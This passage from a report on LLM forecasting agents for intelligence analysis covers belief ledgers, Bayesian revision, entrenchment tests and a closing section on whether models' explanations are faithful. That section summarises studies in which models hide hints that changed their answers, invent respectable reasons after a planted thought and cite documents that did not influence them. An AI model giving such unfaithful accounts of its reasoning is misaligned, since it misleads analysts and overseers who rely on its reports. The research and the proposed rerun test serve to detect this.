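Ye and colleagues studied a situation closer to an agency's, because their agents return to the same question on later dates. They tested 12 models on 230 events that opened and closed between March and May 2026. Each model forecast every event on at least three dates and could search only news published by then. In one condition the model started afresh each time, and in the other it received its own notebook from the previous date but none of its earlier conversation or search results. The researchers ran every forecast four times, with a separate notebook for each of the four series.

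The notebook's clearest benefit was lower cost. For the five commercial models, the only ones with comparable prices, it cut the cost of a forecast by a median of 24%. The saving ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 33% for GPT-5.5, whose cost per forecast fell from $5.85 to $3.90. Nearly all of the saving came after the first date, and it was largest when little new evidence had appeared, as would be expected if the agents were reusing old findings instead of searching for them again.

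With the notebook, accuracy as measured by the Brier score improved for six models and worsened for the other six. Some of the improvements had little to do with better judgment. The researchers replaced every unusable answer with equal probabilities for all outcomes, and four of the six models that improved also gave far fewer unusable answers with the notebook. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's unusable answers fell from 4.5% to 0.5%, and its improvement disappeared when the comparison included only forecasts that were usable in both conditions.

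The notebook also did not appear to make repeated series agree more closely. Ye and colleagues report the standard deviation of each model's average Brier score across its four series. With the notebook, this rose for at least seven of the 12 models, including GPT-5.5 (from 0.002 to 0.005) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 0.012 to 0.019), but fell for MiniMax M2.5 (from 0.012 to 0.007). Four series give only a rough estimate of this spread, and average scores can't show whether a second analyst with a second notebook would have reached the same judgment on a particular event.

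Notebooks might even make parallel series disagree more. An agent that starts afresh each time can recover from a misreading on the first date. An agent with a notebook may carry the misreading forward, while another agent carries forward something else. Each series would then look consistent from date to date but disagree with the other.

The quality of a model's ledger may matter more than simply having one. Ye and colleagues counted the newly dated claims that each model recorded, relative to what the other models recorded for the same event and date. Models that recorded more also improved more between their first and last forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.31 for the number of searches. The first correlation fell to 0.60 when the researchers ignored small differences in how models typed outcome names. These results don't prove that careful records improve forecasts,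 since a capable model would probably do both well. The models also supplied the dates themselves, and some may be wrong.

### Comparing notes without passing on the answer

*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach with a system called Milkyway. Milkyway also returns to open questions, and after each visit it fills in a note with fixed fields for its prediction, the arguments on each side, the sources it used or checked, and its remaining concerns. A separate editing stage compares the notes from successive visits to find where the prediction or its rationale changed, and works out what the system should have done differently on the earlier visit.

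The next forecast receives only the lessons, written as short instructions about what to track, how to find and check evidence, and when to stay uncertain. The editor is not allowed to pass on earlier predictions or raw evidence, which keeps the old number from influencing the new forecast. The notes themselves would be a useful source for a change note, because their fixed fields make it easy to compare the reasoning from May and June.

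Wei and colleagues tested the method on daily visits to each question over the four days before it resolved. They compared it with an agent that kept no record and, for GPT-5.4, with one that kept free-form notes of the same size. Each figure is the improvement in average score from the first visit to the last.

| Model and date | Questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Milkyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
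| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | +0.9 | +6.0 | +14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | +7.8 | +7.8 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | +3.7 | – | +13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | +4.5 | – | +15.5 |

Milkyway improved most in every row. But the samples are small, and three of the four rows come from the same day's questions, so the results are weaker evidence than four independent tests.

One question was about migration into Hebei province in China, and the correct figure was 4.48. Milkyway's four predictions were 35.20, 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to instructions that sent the agent to the correct page of a migration website. But under their schedule, the agent could not have received any instructions before its third prediction, so the large correction in the second must have had another cause. The instructions may have helped the later runs stay on the correct page.

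The agent with free-form notes answered 27.10, 28.10, 27.10 and 27.30, using the wrong statistic every time. Its answers were much more consistent than those of the agent without memory, which went from 0.98 to 33.60 and then to about 27. An inspector who checked only for consistency would have preferred the free-form notes, even though they did not correct the mistake.

### Products weeks apart

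These experiments cover much shorter periods than most intelligence questions. Murphy's agent finishes a question in one to eight minutes, and a fold carries information between stages of a single session. Milkyway's visits were a day apart. Forecast-Dojo's schedule gives three forecast dates to events with 12 or fewer eligible days, and only 67 of the 230 events had a fourth date, so many of the gaps between forecasts were only a few days.

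An agency may return to a question after two months with a new analyst, a new model and twice as much material. A belief state that keeps judgments consistent over ten steps of one search might be much less useful then. Old entries could refer to documents the new analyst can't find, or the new model might interpret the same note differently. None of the four papers tests whether a belief state still helps after such changes.

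The outcomes they measure, accuracy and cost, also differ from what ICD 203 requires. A forecaster can become more accurate without being able to say how its view differs from last month's. A more direct test would rerun a set of old questions weeks later, with and without the ledger, leaving the folders unchanged. The forecasts should stay the same, apart from the effect of having less time remaining. The tester could then add one important report to each folder and check whether the model identified it as the difference.

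### A ledger for State A

By 22 May, the analyst's ledger might look like this. It follows the format in Forecast-Dojo but adds the date the agency received each report.

| | Claim | Points towards | Date of evidence | Received | Status | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three brigades are near the border | Invasion | 24 April | 25 April | Active | Satellite images |
| 2 | The deployment is an exercise that ends on 20 May | No invasion | 26 April | 26 April | Superseded by 4 | State A's defence ministry |
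| 3 | The lead brigade has too little fuel for a long advance | No invasion | 27 April | 28 April | Superseded by 5 | Single source |
| 4 | The brigades are still in place | Invasion | 21 May | 21 May | Active | Satellite images |
| 5 | The brigade short of fuel is a different one, far from the border | Neither | 29 April | 22 May | Active | Second source, arrived late |
| 6 | No troops have crossed the border | No invasion | 22 May | 22 May | Active | 39 days remain |

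The extra column, which gives the date of receipt, matters for entry 5. The evidence dates from 29 April, before the product of 1 May, but the agency received it three weeks after that product. A reader who saw only the date of the evidence would conclude that the agency had the report all along and that any change in judgment came from different reasoning. The date of receipt shows that the report was new information.

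Entry 6 is easy to forget because no document prompts the analyst to record it. If the risk were the same every day, three quiet weeks alone would lower a forecast of 60% to about 45%. A ledger that contained only incoming reports would omit that 15-point drop. The new forecast might still be about 60% if entries 4 and 5 raised it by as much as the passing of time lowered it. The analyst could then describe her judgment as consistent with the earlier one, but she would see from the ledger that its basis had changed considerably.

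After a claim is superseded, the forecast is not updated until the analyst's model reads the revised ledger and produces a new probability, which will vary between runs like any other. Doyle's program would instead have withdrawn every belief that depended on entry 3. The ledger narrows down the possible reasons for a changed forecast but does not prove which of them caused it.

### What else the agency should file

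The agency can give the model only the ledger, since a model works well with a short record. The agency can still file everything the model no longer sees, so that inspectors have the complete record they need. For each product, it should keep the following alongside the ledger.

| Item | Why a later analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| The published wording, probability, confidence level and date | To compare the new judgment with what readers received |
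| Every document supplied or opened, in its exact version and order | To tell new information from a new reading of old information |
| The full prompt, including any earlier product or ledger | To rule out a change in wording |
| The model version, settings, tools and date of each run | To rule out a change in the system |
| Every run, including failures and answers the analyst rejected | To know how much the forecasts varied |
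| The analyst's own edits | To separate the model's judgment from hers |

If an agent runs searches, the record should also include its queries and the results it received but did not open. Along with the date of receipt, these help analysts distinguish new information from a report that an earlier run missed.

Keeping every run also prevents readers from mistaking a result the analyst selected for the model's average. Suppose five runs on 1 May gave 35%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, and the analyst published the last because it fitted her own view. If she files only that run, a colleague who gets an average of 49% on 22 May will see a fall of 11 percentage points. If she files all five, he will see that the model's average has not changed and that the published figure partly reflected her own judgment.

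When the product goes out, the agency should save a read-only copy of the whole record and start the next record from a duplicate. Otherwise, later corrections will mix with the original entries. The fuel claim was still active on 1 May, so anyone who wants to know why the analyst wrote "likely" that day needs to see the record with that claim still active.

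## Whether models revise by the right amount

An analyst with a good ledger knows which reports have arrived since her last product, but she still has to judge how much they should change the forecast. If a model changes it too little or too much, the change note will cite a real report to explain a revision of the wrong size.

### The arithmetic of a revision

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A forecast of 60% means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. To take account of a new report, the analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the report would be if an invasion were coming with how probable it would be if not:

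$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(\text{not }A\mid x)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid \text{not }A)}$$

Suppose a source reports that State A has moved field hospitals to the border. Here $A$ is the invasion and $x$ is the report. The analyst puts the chance of receiving such a report at 40% if an invasion is coming and 20% if one isn't. The ratio is 2, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 3, and the forecast rises from 60% to 75%.

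The next day a partner agency forwards the same source's account under a new reference number. A model that treats it as a second, independent report will double the odds again, to 6, and forecast 86%. But once the analyst has the original, a copy is equally likely to arrive whether or not State A means to invade, so its ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 75%. The mistake adds 11 percentage points and changes the published word from "likely" to "very likely".

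Real reports often overlap only partly. Two sources may have spoken to the same truck driver, but each may also have seen something else. The ratio for the second report is then between 1 and 2, and the analyst can estimate it only by asking how surprising the report is given everything she already has.

Analysts can also use the rule backwards to work out how much weight a model gave the evidence. If a model moves from 60% to 65% after the first hospital report, it has multiplied the odds by only 1.24. An analyst who thinks the report is twice as likely if an invasion is coming as if it isn't can conclude that the model has under-updated, meaning that it moved less than the evidence warrants. Outside invented cases, nobody knows the true ratio, so researchers have to compare models' revisions with human forecasts, the models' own earlier estimates or what eventually happened.

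### Why revisions should average zero

One of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks requires today's forecast to equal the expected next one (the average over all possible news), and Bayes' rule shows why. If $x$ runs over everything the analyst might learn, then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,P(A\mid x)=\sum_x P(A\text{ and }x)=P(A)$$

Mathematicians call this condition the martingale property. In the hospital case, the report had a 32% chance of arriving, which would have raised the forecast to 75%. Its absence would have been mild evidence against an invasion and lowered the forecast to about 53%, so the weighted average is still 60%. The condition is also common sense, because if she already expected next week's forecast to average 70%, she would have no good reason to publish 60% today. If an outsider can predict revisions, on average, from the old forecast alone, there is an error somewhere.

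The rule constrains only the average revision, so an analyst can be nearly sure that her next revision will be downward even if her forecasts are sound. Suppose she forecasts a 60% chance of invasion, with 60 days left and the same risk each day. Her forecast has about a 1.5% chance of rising to 100% tomorrow because the invasion starts, and a 98.5% chance of falling to 59.4%. An inspector who saw twenty small cuts in a row would be wrong to conclude from them that she had been revising too slowly.

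### A comparison with human crowds

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses human forecasters as the standard for judging models. Its framework, EvolveCast, draws yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events and can revise their forecasts as often as they like. When a volunteer commented on a question, the researchers took the comment as a sign of news, searched for articles from the week before and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 pairs, each matching a question with a news item.

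Each model forecast a question as of the day it opened, then again as of the day of the news, with the news item in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's over the same period. They ignored the outcome because a forecaster who raises a probability from 10% to 20% on good evidence has done nothing wrong if the event then doesn't happen.

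The results don't support the first part of the abstract's claim that models often moved in the right direction but not far enough. The models matched the crowd's direction of change (up, down or none) in only 21% to 35% of cases, about what guessing among the three labels would achieve. When the researchers asked for the direction without any probabilities, the best model reached 49%.

The answer format may explain some of the failures. Models gave their probabilities on a ten-point scale, but any movement in the crowd's figure counted as a change, so a model that sensibly stayed at 7 when the crowd moved by one percentage point was marked wrong.

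The evidence that the shifts were too small is better but indirect, because the published errors are squared and so do not show whether a shift was too small or too big. The larger models strongly favoured "still" when asked for a direction, and every model ended further from the crowd after the news than before it, as would happen if the crowd moved and the model did not. Both findings suggest under-updating, but the comparison with the crowd is rough because the researchers converted the crowd's probabilities to a scale on which a rise from 60% to 80% counts as about 10 points.

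Giving the two larger reasoning models the whole sequence of news items instead of only the latest one lowered their agreement with the crowd by about three points. Showing models the crowd's forecast made no measurable difference.

All six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. The result matters to an agency that plans to run such a model on an isolated network. It is weak evidence about the much larger models that lead current rankings, but the agency could run the same test on one of them.

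### Beliefs that harden without evidence

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the expected-revision rule into a test that needs neither a crowd nor an outcome. The tester records a model's belief before and after it reasons about each of many questions, then fits a straight line to the revisions:

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=M\,b_{\text{before}}+c+\text{error}$$

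The slope $M$ is the score. If it is positive, beliefs that began high tend to rise and beliefs that began low tend to fall, relative to the average revision, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% gains six points more than one that starts at 20%.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three tasks: forecasting public events, arguing value-laden questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and deciding whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. A separate judge, usually GPT-4o, scored how strongly the text leaned towards "yes" at each step.

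When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the value questions. If a slope of 0.037 held for ten steps, two forecasts that began 20 points apart would end about 29 points apart without any new information. A prompt urging critical thinking barely changed the overall average (0.072 with it and 0.075 without). In the forecasting debates, 12 of 18 slopes were negative and none differed clearly from zero, so having a model debate a copy of itself may at least stop this drift.

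In forecasting, set-ups with larger scores were also less accurate. The researchers could not show the same link for paper reviews, where they suspect the acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth.

"Entrenchment" may be too strong a word for some of these results. A positive slope shows that the beliefs are wrong at some point, but not when. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so a model could start too cautiously and move away from 50% as it reasoned, which would produce a positive slope while its forecasts improved. For the forecasting task, the link between positive slopes and poor accuracy is evidence against this explanation. The judge may also contribute to the slope, because prose often starts tentatively and ends firmly, and a change of tone is easy to mistake for a change of belief.

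The experiment also gave the models no outside evidence partway through, so it measures what happens when a model keeps thinking about a fixed folder, not how the model responds to a new report.

### How noise hides entrenchment

An agency could calculate the same slope from forecasts made weeks apart, without waiting for the events to resolve, but it would first have to account for run-to-run variation. If one run's forecast is high by chance, the next run's will probably be lower, and the model will appear to have moderated a strong judgment. Across many questions, this lowers the slope.

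Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across questions, of the model's long-run average forecasts, and $s$ the standard deviation between runs on one question. If the two dates use separate runs, the slope the tester can expect to observe is

$$M_{\text{observed}}=(1+M)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}-1$$

If $\sigma$ is 25 points and $s$ is the 9.4 points that Murphy measured for an agent without a belief state, a model with no entrenchment would show a slope of −0.12 and seem to overreact. A model with true entrenchment of 0.10 would show −0.04, and a tester would probably pass it. Averaging five runs for the earlier forecast would raise this second model's observed slope to about +0.07. Noise in the later forecast scatters the points but does not bias the fitted line.

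The positive slopes that He and colleagues report are probably less affected by this, because their "after" belief continues the same text as the "before" belief, so an unusual opening still influences the end. Errors by the judge would still lower the slopes, so the true slopes may be somewhat higher.

### Three months of replayed news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), a simulation, is the closest experiment to an agency's routine. It gave agents 330 questions that resolved between 1 January and 28 March 2026 and replayed the period one day at a time. Each day the agents could search a news archive that stopped at the simulated date, see which questions had resolved, and change any open forecast. Half of the questions concerned diplomacy, international politics or war. One asked who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister.

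The agents named up to five possible answers per question and gave each a probability. The main score is 1 for full confidence in the right answer, 0 for making no forecast and −1 for full confidence in a wrong one. GPT-5.5 did best and improved throughout. By the end, its top answer was correct for about 25% of questions. The other models all started below zero. They improved little with their usual software but rose above zero once the researchers added structured notes, feedback and forecasting guidelines.

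Several agents revised too rarely. In early trials, DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar. After the researchers changed the prompt to encourage updates, DeepSeek V4 Pro revised its forecasts on almost every question and made up for much of the weakness of its first forecasts.

GLM-5.1 was the most cautious model. It gave a probability of 50% or more to only 3.7% of its wrong final answers, compared with 27.4% for GPT-5.5. But it also made the fewest revisions, and it scored poorly because its caution did not make up for responding too little to news.

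GPT-5.5's forecasts on the Nepal question show that a current model can revise sensibly, though this is one favourable case among 330. The forecasts moved with the betting market's after a slight delay, and the researchers judged the evidence the model cited reasonable.

The most troubling result came from a version of the simulation in which no new articles arrived after the first day. GPT-5.5 kept revising anyway. Its revisions mostly made it surer of what it already believed, and its score eventually fell below zero. He and colleagues found that older models also grew surer of their existing beliefs within a single answer, but GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, did so over weeks. Every revision would have needed a change note, and there was no honest reason to give in one.

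### Bayes' rule with a model's numbers

If models misjudge the size of revisions, software could do the multiplication for them. Murphy tried this on 80 questions, using search results that his forecasting agent had already collected. For each batch of results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical they would look if the event were going to happen and, in a separate call, how typical if it weren't. The software turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and updated the odds:

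$$\log o_{\text{new}}=\log o_{\text{old}}+\alpha\log\frac{r_{\text{yes}}+0.5}{r_{\text{no}}+0.5}$$

Here $o$ stands for the odds and $r$ for the ratings. Adding 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite ratio. The factor $\alpha$ discounts the evidence, because successive searches often turn up the same facts and plain multiplication would count them repeatedly. Ratings of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 1.89. Without the discount, this ratio would raise a probability of 60% to 74%, but with $\alpha$ at 0.35 the probability rises only to 65%.

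| Method | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Starting forecast, no evidence | 63.1 |
| Bayes' rule, each batch rated without regard to earlier ones | 63.1 |
| Bayes' rule, each batch rated in light of earlier evidence | 65.7 |
| The model writes its own new probability | 70.4 |

The looser method easily outperformed the formula, even though Murphy had favoured the formula by choosing each $\alpha$ to suit these same questions. When the ratings did not take earlier evidence into account, the best $\alpha$ was 0.05, so the formula worked best when it gave almost no weight to what the searches had found. These results do not count against Bayes' rule itself, because the ratios put into it were poor.

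A uniform discount is also a crude way to correct for repetition, because it treats a copied report the same as an independent one. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the hospital report and its copy together double the odds, which is correct. But two independent reports of the same strength would also only double the odds, when they should raise the forecast to 86%.

With the formula, an analyst could state how many points each report contributed, which she cannot do when a model writes a new number directly. But judging by Murphy's evidence, her forecast would be less accurate.

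In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used prompt instructions to handle duplicates. For comparison with their own trained agent, they adapted Murphy's method and required the model to assess every search result before using it. They told the model to check whether a result contains new facts or repeats the same underlying source. They gave a worked example in which a republished report leaves the probabilities unchanged, and warned the model not to force a change. These rules are also right for the analyst's forwarded report. But the researchers did not measure how often the model recognised a duplicate, so it is unclear whether the instructions worked.

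The study's main contribution was to train the model GLM-4.5-Air by scoring its forecasts at several dates against the eventual outcome. To find out what had improved, the researchers gave the trained and untrained versions identical articles. The trained version's Brier score was better by about 0.06, on the 0-to-2 scale used in this test. Without any articles it was still better by 0.035, so more than half of the gain came from a better general sense of how sure to be. The remaining 0.025 or so suggests that the model also learned to draw more from the same evidence.

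Leaving in a standard step of the training algorithm, which rescales the rewards, had a large effect on the size of the model's probabilities. The model became overconfident, though it chose the right outcome about as often as before. Two versions of a model could therefore predict the same outcome but give different probability bands.

### Small steps

Atanasov and colleagues reported in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020) that human forecasters who make frequent small revisions tend to be more accurate. Goel and colleagues cite this research as showing that continual updating leads to better forecasts. That may be true, but people who follow a question closely might also forecast well for other reasons.

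Bayes' rule gives some reason to expect a good forecaster to make many small revisions for each large one. Most days bring little evidence that distinguishes an invasion from an exercise. A report only 1.1 times as likely before an invasion as before an exercise should raise the probability of an invasion from 60% to about 62%.

Small revisions are a poor target for a model, however, because a forecast that changed by two points a day through chance alone would resemble a careful human's record. A correct revision from 60% to 75% could also be mistaken for chance, since two single runs can differ by 26 points. An agency that wanted its models to imitate good human forecasters would have to average enough runs to make small revisions detectable, and check that each revision followed a dated piece of evidence.

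### Steadiness and anchoring

In FutureSim, Goel and colleagues tested three models without written notes of their earlier work, and all three did worse than they had with notes. When a search returned weak or outdated articles, agents with notes often kept a sensible forecast, while agents without notes reasoned from scratch and shifted sharply towards whatever the articles suggested.

The same notes did harm when they were wrong. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat their own old rationales and lessons as settled truth and then make overconfident mistakes. They don't report how often this happened. A ledger entry that reads "State A's exercises always end on time" may have begun as a guess in one run, but in the next run it appears in the same format as a confirmed fact.

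To measure how well agents could recover from a bad start, the researchers gave every model the first forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest agent. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM-5.1 improved less, and Qwen hardly improved at all. None reached zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though they kept receiving evidence from resolved questions that the forecasts they started with were bad.

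Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents failed to move away from bad anchors. Their prompt probably contributed. It told agents not to forecast a question again from scratch, and to change a forecast only if they found specific new evidence. An agent that thought an inherited 80% was absurd was not allowed to change it for that reason alone. In ICD 203's terms, the prompt allowed changes based on new information but not on different reasoning. An agency could easily write the same rule to stop its models from changing judgments without cause, and so preserve its earlier mistakes.

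Starting afresh also has a mixed record. When GPT-5.5 answered each question separately on the day before it resolved, without seeing any earlier forecast, its top answer was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% when it revised its forecasts through the simulation. Answering separately also let it give each question its full attention, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap. Its probabilities scored no better when it answered separately. Ye and colleagues found almost no difference between a version of their trained agent that carried a notebook from date to date and one that did not (Brier scores of 0.630 and 0.626, respectively).

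An analyst could do both. On 22 May she could run the model several times with the full record and several times with only the evidence from the ledger, leaving out the old probability and the argument for it. In his Bayesian test, Murphy similarly removed the running probability from the summary so that it could not influence the ratings.

Suppose the runs with the full record average 61% and the others average 74%. The old figure may be keeping the forecast too low, or the old argument may contain a point that isn't obvious from the evidence alone. She can read that argument and decide whether it is still valid. None of these experiments tested whether hiding the old figure removes the anchoring while preserving the record's reduction in scatter.

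## Whether the stated reason for a change is the real one

If the analyst shows the model Monday's 60% and Tuesday's 50% and asks why they differ, the model will probably cite something real, such as the fuel report, whether or not that caused the drop. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what caused the model's answer.

### Why a model cannot look up its reasons

A model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by adding one token at a time to the text so far. Suppose that in Tuesday's run "60" and "50" were almost equally probable as the forecast, and the random draw produced "50". That token is the only trace of the draw. When the analyst asks for a reason, the model continues a text in which the forecast is 50%, so it is likely to argue for 50%.

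*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) showed that a model can report an earlier choice it never made. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run of a given model contained the same text, so the model was in the same state and no run could hold a choice that the others lacked. When asked which option they had chosen, the models still named one, and their answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

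He then let sampling determine the choice and left the result in the conversation. The models later made up reasons to support whichever option had come up. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, they repeated the supplied reason.

If a different run or an older version wrote Monday's forecast, Tuesday's model has no more information about it than any other reader of the same page. Even models' descriptions of their own habits appear to be unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a committee of other models predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as the model's own answer did, when the committee and the model both had the details of the test item.

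Asking for an explanation can also change the judgment. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models what probability various words express. Requesting an explanation usually made the answers vary less, but for the word "possible" it made the answers of several leading models, including GPT-5.1, vary much more. If an analyst asks for reasons in one run but not in another, the request itself may therefore account for a difference between the two judgments.

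### Hints with a known effect

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know the true cause, so they usually introduce one themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step reasoning.

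In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason at length before answering. They then examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so more detail did not indicate that an explanation was honest.

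Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered each question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong option. When a model switched to the hinted option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
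| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The top row matters most for changed judgments, because an old product in the prompt is such a cue. A model might stay near 60% mainly because the old product gave that figure, but attribute its estimate to the evidence. That explanation would be as unfaithful as a false explanation for changing a judgment.

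The 35.5% acknowledgment rate is probably too low because some answers would have changed without any hint. Young's sixth hint only moved the target option to position A and added no text, yet 186 answers changed to the target. If as many as 186 of the 650 changes in the top row were accidental, the models had no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the rate for the rest would be about 50%. The rate also depends on the choice of judge. A second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models, gave a rate of 68.6% for the top row.

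All these figures concern the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The prompt asked only for a choice among four options, so a short answer had little room to mention the hint. Still, a change note written from the final answer alone could omit a cause that appears in the reasoning, so analysts should read the reasoning where a provider shows it.

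### Asking a model why its answer changed

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, came closer to the analyst's question. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, a list that almost always included Albert Einstein. They then planted an instruction to leave him out, written as the model's own thought, at the start of its reasoning. Some of the planted reasons were absurd (the model hates humans) and others were plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name). Across 50 such questions, the share of lists that included the expected item fell by 56 to 93 percentage points.

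The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing. They counted an answer as disclosure only if the model gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Disclosed an absurd reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Instead, the models often invented respectable criteria, such as representing different fields of science. An analyst reading only the list and the explanation would have had no reason to be suspicious.

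Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report follow-up answers for all 30,000 runs with a planted thought, which would include runs where the item stayed on the list and the model had nothing to explain. In the runs with a plausible reason, DeepSeek-R1 kept the item 44% of the time. If the total includes those runs, its disclosure rate among lists that did change could be as high as 63%. Even so, the smallest model almost never gave the true cause.

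*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the reasoning behind opposite answers from the same model. The study gave eight models factual questions and a document with a false answer. In one condition the model received the document after answering, and in another the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases the same model accepted the false answer in one condition and rejected it in the other.

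Reasoning was almost as similar in pairs of runs that reached opposite answers (0.784) as in pairs that reached the same answer (0.817), while reasoning on unrelated questions scored 0.140. In two runs asking about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then accepted in one run that he might be a politician and rejected this in the other. The facts were the same in both runs, so listing them could not explain why the answers differed.

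The similarity score somewhat exaggerates the problem, because such measures depend more on shared subject matter than on whether the conclusion was reversed. GPT-4o was also an exception, because its reasoning changed measurably when its answer did, typically from citing specific facts to stating a lack of knowledge. That result is based on only 12 pairs, and most of the other models had fewer.

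Models also give unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithfulness it counted was a model using different lines of reasoning to support the same answer to logically contradictory questions. Models trained to reason did better but still showed the problem. A model's answer can also change during reasoning in ways that a short explanation leaves out. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models at successive points in their reasoning and forced an answer. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer briefly changed and then changed back about three times per reasoning text.

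### Citations added afterwards

A change note usually relies on a citation, so it matters whether the cited document influenced the judgment. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a citation as faithful only if the document influenced the statement it supports. A model can instead write the statement from what it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested for this by inserting statements from a system's answers into unrelated documents. The system then cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The system's design may have encouraged this behaviour, since it first wrote an answer without citations and then rewrote it with them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a similar rate, about one unfaithful citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They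 also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model it was trained from, and one was slightly worse.

These rates are for single facts, where a document can plainly support the answer. No sentence in a document can support a forecast of 58% that plainly, and nearly every report in the folder could be cited for or against it, so the rate for forecasts might well be higher.

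Readers can't detect a false reason from how well it is written. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring in each problem. The red herring lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%, but the share of coherent responses fell only from 86% to 85%.

### A rerun test for a change note

The analyst can test a stated reason by removing it. Suppose she published an estimate of 60% yesterday, and a report arrived overnight saying that State A had cancelled all army leave. The model now gives 68% and names that report as the reason. She can check the claim in six steps.

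1. Save yesterday's folder and today's, and turn off the model's search tools. Otherwise each run may find different evidence, as in Murphy's five WorldAtlas forecasts.
2. Run yesterday's folder again several times with today's model, prompt and settings.
3. Run today's folder the same number of times.
4. Remove the leave report and any copies of it from today's folder, and run that version.
5. Put the leave report back, remove a different new report, and run that version as a control.
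6. Compare the averages with the differences that chance alone would produce.

The leave report should be the last document in the folder, so that removing it doesn't change the positions of the others. If weeks have passed between products, every run should receive the current date and the fact that no troops have crossed the border, so that the passing time has the same effect in all of them.

With 30 runs of each version, the results might look like this.

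| Folder | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Yesterday's | 60% |
| Today's | 68% |
| Today's without the leave report | 61% |
| Today's without another new report | 67% |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, chance differences between averages of 30 runs will usually stay within about 5 points. The 8-point rise is therefore real, and removing the leave report undoes most of it. If the third average had been 67%, the change note would have been false, even though the leave report was genuine, recent and relevant. If the first two averages had both been 64%, there would have been no change to explain.

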